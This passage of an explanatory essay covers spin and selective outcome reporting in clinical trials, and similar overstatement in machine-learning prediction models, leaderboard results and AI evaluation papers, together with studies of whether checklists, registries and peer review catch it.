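In every survey, spin was more common in the abstract's conclusions than in its results, which makes sense because authors have more freedom in interpreting a number than in reporting it. Much of the spin was also severe. Chiu and colleagues combined eight surveys that had graded its severity and found a high level of spin in the conclusions of 30% of abstracts. These conclusions, for example, recommended the treatment for patients or expressed no uncertainty.

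Muller and colleagues expected infographics to be especially prone to spin, because designers cut text to make them attractive. They found spin in 33% of infographics, 26% of abstracts and 26% of full texts, a difference that could be due to chance. In the results alone, though, the odds of spin were about twice as high in infographics as in abstracts and four times as high as in full texts. Some infographics may have had no spin in their conclusions only because they had no conclusions, as was the case for 37 of the 119.

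### Why the surveys disagree

Chiu and colleagues found rates of spin ranging from about 10% of abstracts, in a survey of lung cancer trials, to all ten papers in a survey of trials of implantable defibrillators. The rates vary partly because the surveys counted different kinds of trials. The median rate in abstracts was about 60% among trials with a non-significant primary outcome, but about 16% in the two surveys that included trials regardless of their result. Authors have less reason to use spin when a drug has clearly worked.

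The choice of journals may also affect how much spin a study finds. Muller and colleagues searched only journals in the top fifth of their fields, and within that group they found slightly less spin in the full texts and infographics of higher-impact journals. They give this focus on top journals as one reason their rates are about half of those from 2010. Reporting may also have improved, since their trials were more than a decade newer, but the two samples differ too much to tell.

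Estimates of spin also depend on how researchers define it. Chiu and colleagues sorted the definitions in 35 reports into four groups: any misleading presentation, conclusions that did not match the results, causal claims from studies that could not support them, and findings stretched too far. Even within one survey, the estimate changes with the threshold. *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* reported actual spin in 75% of the trials and potential spin in 85%.

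Applying any of these definitions takes judgement. *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians*, by Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues (2017), describes an experiment in which one abstract's conclusion begins with "strong evidence" that exercise does *not* relieve hot flushes and similar symptoms of menopause. It then adds that exercise may slightly improve sleep and mood. The researchers classed this as an overstatement because the improvements were on secondary outcomes and were not significant after correction for multiple tests. Another reader might find it a fairly candid summary.

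Most survey teams had two people judge each paper independently and settle disagreements by discussion. This guards against one person's quirks, but two colleagues can share the same idea of what counts as spin. Chiu and colleagues report that of 23 teams that devised their own form for recording spin, only 11 had piloted the form or tested its reliability. Only two of the 34 surveys hid details such as the authors, journal or funder from the people judging the papers. Spin rates of 50% in one specialty and 60% in another are therefore weak evidence that the second is worse. It is much safer to conclude that spin is common in trials with disappointing results, since teams with different methods keep finding it.

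Industry-funded studies were about as likely as others to contain spin when Chiu and colleagues pooled seven of the surveys, covering 1,110 studies (risk ratio 1.08, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.34). Companies do sometimes spin on purpose. In internal documents about one drug, researchers found an email with the subject line "spinning Serpell", a reference to a trial's lead investigator. Its writer asked how to "make it sound better than it looks on the graphs". But academics also have careers and favourite theories to protect, and the average rates suggest that they spin about as often.

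### Does spin change readers' minds?

In 2014 Boutron and colleagues reported SPIIN, a randomised trial of spin. They took 30 published abstracts of cancer trials, all with non-significant primary outcomes and conclusions that contained spin, and rewrote each one without the spin. They masked the treatment names and kept the two versions similar in length. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians, most of whom had run or published trials, to read one abstract each, half in the original version and half in the rewritten one.

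The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports that readers of spun abstracts rated the treatment's likelihood of benefiting patients at an average of 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.9 among the other readers. The difference of 0.71 points has a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. The estimated difference is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small. Readers of the spun versions also rated the trials as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1), so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong and still thought the treatment more likely to help.

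Shinohara and colleagues found no such effect. They randomly assigned 622 Japanese primary care physicians to read one of five psychiatry abstracts with either its original, overstated conclusion or a corrected one, and analysed 567 responses. The average rating of the treatment was 4.10 with the overstatement and 4.18 without it. The confidence interval rules out an effect much larger than 0.28 points in the direction of SPIIN's result. The physicians also rated the overstated conclusions as about one point less valid, and more than 60% said they had relied mainly on the results section.

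In SPIIN, the researchers rewrote the whole abstract, adding results that the original authors had left out and removing ones they had overemphasized. Shinohara and colleagues changed only the conclusion, and both versions of their abstract gave the primary outcome result. Perhaps spin misleads experienced readers mainly when that result is omitted, and does little harm when it is reported. But some of the overstatements in Shinohara's trial were mild, and only 11% of the invited physicians visited the website, so those who took part may have been unusually careful readers.

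A third experiment suggests that reporting the primary result in full is not always enough to keep an abstract from misleading readers. Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation*, invented a trial of two drugs for back pain, "Naranex" and "Bulofil", and wrote its abstract in several versions. The spun version gave the primary result with its confidence interval and a p-value of 0.06, but it also had a title stating that Naranex worked better, favourable results from two subgroups and a very positive conclusion. Readers rated their agreement that Naranex was better on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), and the median was 6 for the spun version and 1 for the plain version.

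This large gap probably exaggerates the harm, because 81% of the 297 participants were students and the researchers had used a lot of spin. The plain version also seems to have misled people in the opposite direction. The estimated benefit was the same in every version, 1.31 points on a disability scale. Yet without any spin, the median answer rose from 1 to 7 when the researchers changed the p-value from 0.06 to 0.04 and replaced "no statistically significant difference" with a statement that the difference was significant. Two nearly identical results should not change a careful reader's answer that much. With a p-value of 0.06, an answer somewhere in the middle would have been more reasonable than 1 or 6.

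Khanpara and Prakash (2021), in *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?*, describe a smaller test with two versions of one abstract. Physiotherapists who read the spun original were moderately more confident in the treatment, and most did not notice the spin. These experiments suggest that spin can sway readers, and that the size of the effect depends heavily on who is reading and what the abstract leaves out. None measured whether anyone went on to treat a patient differently.

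### Language models as readers

Many people now rely on language models to summarize papers, and a model could either filter out the spin or pass it on. Yun and colleagues gave the 30 pairs of abstracts from SPIIN to 22 models and asked them the same questions the clinicians had answered. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points more beneficial when the abstract was spun, compared with 0.71 points for the clinicians. Every model showed a larger gap than the clinicians did.

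The models could often identify spin when prompted to. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correctly classified 97% of the abstracts, though the average was 67%. But even the models that were good at detecting spin rated treatments much higher when the abstracts were spun. When the researchers had each model check the abstract for spin before rating the benefit, the average gap in ratings shrank to 1.14 points.

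Yun and colleagues also had the models rewrite the abstracts in plain language for the public. Three models that saw only these summaries still rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had been spun. A patient reading such a summary is even less likely to notice the spin than a doctor reading the abstract, because the summary may omit the figures that would reveal it. No patients took part, so it is unknown how much the summaries would mislead people.

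A larger gap does not by itself prove that the models read worse than the clinicians, because the two versions of an abstract often contain different facts, and a reader who trusts the text should answer differently. In one pair, the spun version highlights a significant result among women with mild abnormalities on a cervical screening test, while the rewritten version gives the non-significant result for all the women. GPT-4o Mini rated the benefit at 7 for the spun version and 3 for the rewritten one. The clinicians may have done better partly because they knew from experience how authors write about disappointing trials and discounted both versions.

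The effect was also weaker in a second set of 150 abstracts from other specialties, where a model had written the unspun versions. The average gap there was 1.99 points, and asking the models about spin first helped less. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the gap today. Even so, anyone who uses a model to summarise a trial should ask it explicitly whether the conclusions follow from the primary outcome, and should give it the full paper if possible.

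### Spin about prediction models

Overstatement also occurs in medical machine learning, where researchers train models on patient records to predict, for instance, whether a cancer will return. These studies usually have no single primary outcome that can fail, so the 2010 definition does not fit them well. Researchers typically overstate their results by claiming that a model is ready for use when nobody has tested it outside the data it came from. A model can pick up quirks of one hospital's patients or record-keeping and do much worse elsewhere, so developers need external validation, which means testing the model on patients from a different source.

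Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards*, examined 152 studies of prediction models from 2018 and 2019. In 21 abstracts, researchers recommended their model for daily practice, although 20 of those studies included no external validation. Of 71 abstracts that reported how well the model distinguished patients with the outcome from those without it, 53 did not indicate how precise the figure was, so readers could not tell whether an impressive score was based on thousands of patients or a few dozen.

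Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, examined 62 cancer studies from 2019 and found language in 35 of them that they considered too strong for the evidence. They had searched for terms such as "excellent", "perfect" and "novel", then read each in context. Of the 36 studies with more than one model, 32 compared the models in the discussion section, although none had named this as an aim or calculated how many patients a fair comparison would need. In one study, the researchers set out to develop four models but reported only the "most robust".

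Dhiman and colleagues had no established method for identifying spin in this kind of study, so they described their examples as highly suggestive and did not claim to have measured how common spin was. Both reviews also cover clinical research from before the current wave of language models. Still, they show that authors can overstate results even when they have no failed primary outcome to hide, by recommending a tool because it did well on a test that was too easy.

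### Why a checklist does not stop it

Few of these prediction-model papers are evidence against reporting guidelines, because their authors rarely used one. Only 5 of the 62 cancer studies and 13 of the 152 in the broader review mentioned a guideline. Medical trials are a better test, because those in the 2010 survey appeared a decade after the first CONSORT statement. CONSORT reworded its item on interpretation in 2010, but Jellison and colleagues still found spin in half of the abstract conclusions from 2012 to 2017.

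An author can easily get past that item. The writer of the spun migraine abstract has to confirm that the interpretation is consistent with the results, and she can cite the paragraph of her discussion that compares the two drugs. If she believes that "no significant difference" means "equally good", she will tick the box in good faith. An editor can check whether a paper describes sealed envelopes by finding the sentence, but to check an interpretation he has to know which outcome was primary, read its result and decide for himself what it supports. A busy editor hopes the form will save him that work. Peer reviewers are supposed to do it, but spun abstracts get past them too.

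Jellison and colleagues proposed adding language against spin to CONSORT and asking reviewers to comment on it. Asking reviewers seems more promising because it brings in a judge other than the author. A checklist can help more directly by requiring facts that make spin harder to sustain. Under the CONSORT guideline for abstracts, authors should identify the primary outcome and report its result, and an editor can check in a minute whether they have. The Japanese physicians were not misled when they had this information, but most readers of the Naranex abstract had it too and still agreed that the drug was better.

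## How can selective emphasis survive full disclosure?

Authors can mislead readers without overstating anything. Suppose the team behind the invented migraine trial deleted its claims that the drug was as effective as standard treatment and a valuable new option. The team could still open the abstract with the improvement in sleep and put the number of migraine days in the fourth table of an appendix. The report would still include every result, and every sentence would be accurate.

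Unlike spin, selective emphasis can mislead with entirely accurate wording. It also differs from selective omission in that a determined reader could still find the unfavourable result. Even that reader may not know how to interpret it, because a table of results doesn't show which outcome the investigators set out to test.

### Twenty chances of a fluke

Suppose a drug does nothing, and investigators compare it with a placebo on 20 independent outcomes. On each outcome, luck has a 5% chance of producing a difference that reaches the usual level of statistical significance, and a 95% chance of not doing so. The chance that none of the 20 reaches it is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance that at least one does is therefore

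1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

On average, half of these flukes will make the drug look worse than the placebo. But the chance of at least one in the drug's favour is still 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%.

Outcomes in a real trial are seldom independent. A patient who has fewer migraines will probably also sleep better and miss less work, so 20 measurements on the same patients provide fewer than 20 separate chances for a false positive. The probability of at least one false positive would be 64% if the outcomes were independent and 5% if they always moved together, and most trials lie somewhere in between.

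Suppose the authors lead with a finding that patients slept better on the drug (p = 0.03). If they had named sleep as their primary outcome before the trial began, chance alone would produce a p-value this low only 3% of the time, so the finding is fairly good evidence that the drug helps. If they instead measured 20 independent outcomes and led with the one with the lowest p-value, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong 46% of the time (1 − 0.97^20). The finding is then hardly evidence, even though the patients and measurements are the same.

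A reader who knows there were 20 outcomes can allow for them. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of outcomes, so each would need a p-value below 0.0025. The sleep result's p-value is well above that. If the paper omits the other 19 outcomes, the reader has no reason to apply the correction.

When researchers chose which outcome to emphasize matters as much as how many they tested. Suppose a paper reports all 20 results but doesn't disclose which outcome was chosen first. The reader then can't tell from the results how to interpret the p-value for sleep. If the researchers chose sleep before seeing the data, she can take its p-value more or less at face value. If they noticed it only afterward, she should correct for the other 19 outcomes.

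### Registering the plan

A trial registry is meant to show which outcome investigators chose first. Before enrolling patients, they enter their planned outcomes in a public database that records the date, so anyone can later compare the published paper with the plan. Two of the main registries, ClinicalTrials.gov and ISRCTN, opened in 2000. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring trials to be registered in advance to be considered for publication, according to *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a systematic review.

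Investigators sometimes have good reason to change their plans. A questionnaire may prove confusing, or a pandemic may keep patients away from the clinic. The 2010 version of CONSORT asked authors to define their planned outcomes completely and to report any changes made after the trial began, with reasons. Readers can then decide whether the reasons are convincing. This works only if authors disclose the change or somebody else looks up the plan.

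### COMPare

In late 2015, a team at Oxford looked up the plans for every trial published over six weeks in five leading medical journals, all of them listed as CONSORT endorsers. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) reports what the team found and what happened when they told the journals.

For each of the 67 trials, a researcher looked for a protocol dated before the trial started or, if none could be found, used the registry entry from that time. The researcher then searched the paper and its appendices for every planned outcome and noted any new ones. A second researcher and then a senior academic checked the work. Each trial took one to seven hours. If authors had declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported, whatever the reason for the change.

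In 58 of the 67 trials (87%), authors had departed from the plan without declaring it. The team wrote to the journal about each one.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *The BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
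| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

The percentages for *The BMJ* and *Annals* come from very few trials. Across all five journals, authors had planned 97 primary outcomes. They reported 74 as primary, demoted four to secondary outcomes and left out 19. They also left out 367 of 818 planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new ones without declaring them, so missing results were much more common than demoted ones. But the undeclared additions allow selective emphasis, because readers who assume they were planned will give them too much weight.

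COMPare did not test whether authors made these changes to get better-looking results. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which eight studies examined that question, and switching outcomes favoured significant results in half of the trials. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a 2026 literature review, describes a similar pattern in stroke trials, where omissions tended to go with negative findings and additions with positive ones.

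The letters led to very few corrections. *The Lancet* printed most of those it received, but took an average of 150 days to do so. It gives readers only two weeks to write in. *The BMJ* and *Annals* accepted theirs as online comments. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* rejected all of theirs. Only *The BMJ* formally corrected a paper's account of its outcomes, in a 149-word notice.

### How editors and authors defended themselves

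The *New England Journal* was on the list of CONSORT's endorsers, but its editors wrote, "We do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT." A reader of the list would have had no reason to suspect this.

Its editors and *JAMA*'s also argued that they lacked space to report every planned outcome. This is hard to accept because authors had added almost exactly as many outcomes as they had dropped.

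The *New England Journal* added that any reader could compare the article with the registry and the protocol. Few readers have hours to spend on one paper, and the comparison is easy to get wrong. In a dispute over a hepatitis C trial, the journal's own editors insisted that a missing outcome was in one of the paper's tables. The table gave results from the fourth week of treatment, but the planned test was four weeks after treatment ended.

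Editors at *Annals* objected that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and said they preferred to rely on protocols. Registries do have these faults, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a publicly available protocol from before the trial, so outsiders could not repeat the editors' check. When the COMPare team asked for one protocol that the authors had promised to share on request, the drug company Gilead replied that it was confidential.

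The same editors had a better argument when they wrote that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". COMPare treated every discrepancy as a breach, without judging whether it affected the trial's conclusion. In the *New England Journal*, authors had reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes correctly, yet COMPare still sent letters about 20 of the 22 trials. The share of trials with misleading conclusions may therefore be much lower than 87%. But authors could have avoided each complaint by declaring the change in a sentence, and readers could then have judged how much it mattered.

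Twenty teams of trial authors replied to the 23 published letters. In a companion paper, also called *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) concluded that nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. They were a party to the dispute they were judging, but they posted their scoring of every outcome online, and critics found only two mistakes in 756 discrepancies.

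Some replies had merit. The investigators in PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for high blood pressure, said they had registered all their outcomes before they learned which patients had received which drug. This is much better than choosing outcomes afterwards, since nobody can pick the outcome that favours a drug without knowing who took it. But readers of the paper needed to know that the plan had changed during the trial, and they would have struggled to find out what the plan was because the investigators had posted conflicting versions in two registries and a protocol.

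Researchers who published a trial in *The BMJ* objected when COMPare counted every date on which they had measured depression or anxiety as a separate outcome. Their objection was statistically reasonable, because a patient's scores at nine and 12 months are closely related, so testing at several time points makes a lucky result only slightly more likely than testing at one. They had also published the results for every date. But if different dates count as a single outcome, other researchers could report only the month in which the treatment looked best.

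Another team replied that it would publish the missing outcomes in a later paper and that its first paper had said so. Goldacre and colleagues found no such statement and wrote again to ask where it was. *The Lancet* did not publish their question, and they received no answer.

CONSORT already had an item that should have revealed these discrepancies. But an author who thinks "pre-specified" means "chosen before unblinding" can tick it in good faith, and an editor who reads only the manuscript will see nothing wrong. Finding an undeclared switch requires checking the registry.

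### Have papers come closer to their plans?

The 2023 review pooled research available up to December 2019 and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% had one in a secondary outcome. Many of the underlying surveys did not record whether authors had declared the change, so some of these discrepancies are harmless.

Later surveys give little sign of improvement, though they define a mismatch differently from one another and so are a poor guide to trends. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found a major mismatch between registry and paper in 76 of 285 trials (27%) in journals on digestive and liver disease. In 32 of these trials, the authors had measured the primary outcome at a different time, and in 13 they had promoted a secondary outcome. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria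 intervention trials* (2024) found that the primary outcomes in 124 of 466 papers did not match the registry at all. Only four papers gave specific reasons for a mismatch. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found that authors changed 45 of 102 primary outcomes in early COVID-19 research and justified none of the changes.

Investigators can also change the registered plan. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) compared the earliest and latest registry entries for 54 trials. In 26 of them (48%), investigators had made a major change to a primary outcome, such as adding, removing or redefining one. Fifty-one trials had at least one change of some substance, though many of the changes only made a definition more precise. Investigators usually edited the entry after they finished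 collecting data on the primary outcome (31 trials) or after they published the paper (19 trials). Only three of the 51 papers disclosed a change.

If a trial's registry entry has been revised, the current page may match the paper perfectly. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps the old versions, but readers have to know to look for them.

Some plans are too vague to constrain the investigators. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* (2026), Ying, Ninan and colleagues checked the original entries for 75 trials and found that investigators had completely defined only 13% of their outcomes. One entry listed the proportion of patients whose spinal disease did not progress on X-ray, but gave no cut-off for progression. Investigators who wait until they have the data to choose a cut-off can try several and still appear to have followed the plan.

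Other investigators register their trials late. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (2026) followed trials whose investigators had not registered them in advance in an accepted registry. Journals eventually published 88% of these trials, and only 15% of the published papers disclosed the registration problem.

Checking registry entries no longer takes much labour. Ying and colleagues had language models compare the original and latest entries for 150 trials, for $0.13 to $1.80 per trial. The models found 96% of the outcomes investigators had removed and 98% of those they had added. This method only compares registry entries with each other, so checking a journal article against the registry would take a further step. Still, COMPare gave up its plan to continue monitoring partly because of the workload, and editors now have less reason to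 see workload as an obstacle.

### Choosing the best run

Outside clinical trials, registering a study in advance is still far from standard. Machine-learning researchers can also repeat many experiments in an afternoon, so they have far more results to choose from than a doctor who runs one trial in five years.

Training the same model twice with different random starting values usually produces slightly different scores. If the scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average run. That may be enough to beat a rival method that is equally good. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites work by Hochlehnert and colleagues on mathematical reasoning, in which random seeds, prompt format and even hardware could change the ranking of leading models.

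A researcher can get the same advantage by weakening the comparison. If she tries a hundred settings for her own method and runs the older one on its defaults, the table of results will be accurate and her method will probably do better.

A checklist could include a question about how many runs and settings the authors tried for each method, and how they picked the ones in the paper. Careful authors would then remember to report this, and reviewers would know what to ask about. But no public registry lists the runs that authors leave out, so reviewers would need the experiment logs to check the answer.

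### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Companies have had a similar choice on Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard. Visitors enter a request, see responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisers turn these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores predicts how often one model will beat the other. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

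Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the leaderboard's organisers let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4 and ten from Google between January and March 2025, but none from academic laboratories.

Because each score comes from a limited number of votes, it is partly luck. If a company tests N versions of equal quality and gets the estimated scores β̂₁ to β̂_N, then

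E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ],

which means that the highest score will on average be higher than the score of a version picked at random. A company that publishes only the highest score therefore tends to publish one that flatters the model.

To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points in either direction, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. But a company that could publish either score would choose 1069. If these are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average.

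Real versions differ, so a company has more to gain. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of testing more versions, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

Testing several candidates and releasing the best is also ordinary engineering, and some of the resulting gain is real. Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they cannot show how Meta chose among them or how much it gained by doing so. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and it does not affect the validity of their statistical argument.

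A developer could answer a checklist question about how many versions it had tested, but the organisers run the tests and already have the records, so they don't need to rely on its answer. Singh and colleagues recommend that the organisers publish every score permanently and limit each company to a set number of private versions, for example three at a time. Readers would then know how many attempts lay behind a high score. Choosing which version of a test to report, as in OpenAI's report on its o3 model, raises a similar problem.

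### Testing one model and writing about "AI"

Authors can also name the exact model they tested and still mislead readers, if the name is in the methods section and the abstract refers only to "AI". Gringras and Salahshoor give a hypothetical example from 2026. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, on medical diagnosis, without web search or the extended reasoning that newer models can do. The abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A doctor who reads it may decide that current systems are useless for diagnosis, although the researchers didn't test one.

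Gringras and Salahshoor first posted their audit in May 2026, and the figures here come from the September revision. They searched a large research index for papers from 2022 to early 2026 and collected 112,303 candidates. A language model read the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 papers that tested named models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. It also recorded which models each paper tested and whether the paper drew conclusions about those models or about AI in general. Two people coded a sample by hand so the team could correct for the language model's errors.

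One study used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to compare the best model tested in each paper with the best model publicly available at the time of the test. In the median paper, the tested model was 10.45 points behind, which is about 30% more than Claude Opus 4.5's lead over the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The difference between tested and available models grew by about four points a year. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts contained conclusions about AI in general (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%).

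The size of the gap depends heavily on a guess about dates. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead lowered the median gap to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median was 3.52 points. These papers may be unusually careful, but concluding that the typical paper tests a model somewhat behind the best is safer than relying on the headline figure.

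The audit does not show that authors choose weak models to make AI look bad. Papers with negative conclusions tested models no further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones did. Authors may have used an older model because it was cheaper, or because it was new when they began. A paper's conclusion may still be right despite the gap, since a better model might fail at the same task, but nobody can tell without running the test again.

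A checklist suits this case better than the others because most of the missing information is simple facts. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its items include the exact model version, the test dates, and whether the model's reasoning mode was on. Only 21.2% of the relevant full-text papers disclosed the reasoning mode setting. An editor can check for these details in a minute, and could also require the abstract to name the model, which would help the many readers who read only the abstract.

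The last item, on whether the conclusions match the evidence, calls for the same kind of judgement as CONSORT's item on interpretation, and authors can get past it just as easily. Gringras and Salahshoor have not tested whether the checklist changes what authors write. They plan to repeat the audit in 2028 but acknowledge that only a separate study could show whether the checklist caused any improvement.

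## Do reviewers and editors check the claims?

Editors and reviewers could catch most falsely ticked checklist items, and many undeclared changes to a trial's outcomes, using only the manuscript and its registry entry. Many still get through, partly because journals seldom make one person responsible for checking.

A medical journal typically sends a trial report to two or three outside experts, who review it without pay and advise the editor. In *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2015) ranked reviewers' tasks by importance and compared them with journals' instructions to reviewers. The tasks ranked most important were not the ones editors most often requested.

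Reviewers disagree about whose job it is to compare a manuscript with the registry. *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* (Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud, 2013) surveyed 676 people who had reviewed a trial report in the previous two years. About 31% said the job was the academic editor's, 26% the managing editor's and 25% the reviewer's.

Only 232 of the 676 reviewers (34%) had looked at the registry for the last trial they reviewed. Of the 386 who said they had not, about a third said the manuscript gave no registration number, a third said they had no time, and a quarter said registry entries were of no use to a reviewer. Among those who had looked, nearly 90% said they mentioned discrepancies in their comments, and 20% advised the editor not to accept the paper.

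The true share of reviewers who check is probably lower. Only 37.5% of those invited answered the survey, and many respondents reviewed for leading journals or had published trials themselves, so they probably knew more about registration than most reviewers.

### What changes between submission and publication

BioMed Central's medical journals publish every submitted version of a paper with the reviewers' comments, so outsiders can see what peer review changed. *Impact of peer review on reports of randomised trials* (Hopewell, Collins and colleagues, 2014) compared the first and last versions of 93 trial reports from 2012, all in journals that endorsed CONSORT. The table shows how often authors added an item missing from their first version.

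| Item | Reports lacking it at submission | Authors added it by the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 43 | 22 (51%) |
| How investigators generated the random sequence | 46 | 11 (24%) |
| Sample size calculation | 41 | 9 (22%) |
| Blinding | 57 | 11 (19%) |
| Allocation concealment | 59 | 9 (15%) |
| Details of the trial protocol | 85 | 1 (1%) |

Peer review left most of the gaps unfilled, including those that matter most for judging bias. Registration was the gap most often filled, but reviewers mentioned it for only 11 manuscripts, so at least half of the 22 additions had some other cause. Editors or office staff may have asked for the registration number, but these journals do not usually publish editors' comments.

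Most of the missing items stayed missing because no reviewer asked for them. Reviewers commented on randomisation or blinding in only 29 of the 93 manuscripts, but the authors added or clarified the information in 27 of those. Reviewers also objected to 30 conclusions, and authors toned down 27 of them.

Some requests made the reports worse. Reviewers asked for extra analyses in 20 manuscripts, and in 15 of these the authors added subgroup or sensitivity analyses without telling readers that these were unplanned. Each added analysis is another chance of a fluke, like the 20 outcomes in the earlier example. When asked to justify their sample size, two teams deleted the calculation.

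All 93 reports were published, so the comparison omits any manuscripts that reviewers' criticism kept out of these journals. It also has no control group, and authors may have made some of the changes unprompted. But lack of time is a weak excuse for missing so much, because Hopewell and colleagues needed only 15 to 20 minutes to check a report for the main methodological items. They suggested that a trained editorial assistant could do this before peer review.

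### Reminding reviewers

If reviewers rarely ask about missing items, a journal could remind them to. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) tested this in two randomised trials, reported in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. The larger one covered 510 trial reports that seven journals, including *The BMJ* and *PLOS ONE*, had sent out for review. Half went through the usual process. For the other half, the journal also emailed reviewers ten important CONSORT items that authors often report badly, with a brief explanation of each, and asked them to request anything missing.

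The journals published 243 of the reports. Assessors who did not know which reviewers had received the email judged that 69.3% of the ten items were adequately reported in the reminder group and 66.6% in the other. The difference of 2.7 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of −2.6 to 8.0, so the reminder may have had no effect and is unlikely to have had a large one.

The second trial tested the same kind of email on 245 trial protocols submitted to *BMJ Open*, with ten items from SPIRIT, the equivalent of CONSORT for protocols. In the 178 protocols the journal published, authors adequately reported 46.1% of the items with the reminder and 45.6% without it (difference 0.5 percentage points, −5.2 to 6.3).

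Speich and colleagues suspect that busy, unpaid reviewers did not want another task, and point out that reviewers often know no more about reporting guidelines than authors do. Reviewers may also have overlooked the email, which came separately from the journal's main instructions, or they may have asked for the missing items and been ignored. The team had collected some of the reviewers' comments but not yet analysed them, so it is unclear at which step the reminder failed.

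A trial called PRE-REPORT went further by giving reviewers registration details they would otherwise have had to look up. Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*. All 13 participating medical journals began with their usual process. Then, one at a time and in random order, they started giving reviewers a sheet showing whether and when investigators had registered the trial under review, when they began enrolling patients, and which primary outcome they had registered by then. Editors could also see the sheet.

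The journals published 173 of the study's 419 manuscripts. Under the usual process, 40 of 105 papers (38%) had a primary outcome that matched one the investigators had clearly defined and registered in advance, compared with 27 of 68 (40%) with the sheet. After allowing for the study's design, Jones and colleagues estimated a difference of −6 percentage points, slightly favouring the usual process. The 90% confidence interval ran from −27 to 15, which still allows for a moderate benefit from the sheet.

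The measure was also a strict test of the reviewers. Investigators had registered 49 of the 173 published trials late and seven not at all, and reviewers could do nothing about that except get the paper rejected. A reviewer who persuaded authors to declare a changed outcome would not have improved the score either, because the published outcome would still have differed from the registered one. But even among the 117 published trials registered on time, only 67 had a paper whose outcome matched the registration.

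### Giving one person the job

*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) reports much more success with a different approach. The researchers randomly assigned 24 trial reports at *BMJ Open* to normal peer review, either alone or with an added check by David Blanco, a PhD student who knew CONSORT well. He used the authors' checklist to find the passage for each of eight items, including allocation concealment and blinding, and judged whether it contained everything CONSORT calls for.

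Blanco then wrote out what was missing, with model sentences from the guideline. If authors had called their trial "double-blind", he might ask them to specify who had been unaware of the treatment. The editor sent his requests to the authors along with the reviewers' reports.

All 24 manuscripts came with a completed checklist, but on average they adequately reported only 4.6 of the eight items. After one round of review, the average was 7.01 in the group Blanco had checked and 5.68 in the other. The difference was 1.43 items (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 2.58) after adjusting for the manuscripts' initial scores. Authors revised nine manuscripts in each group. Six of the nine in the checked group ended up adequately reporting all eight items. Only one manuscript in the other group did, and it had reported all eight from the start.

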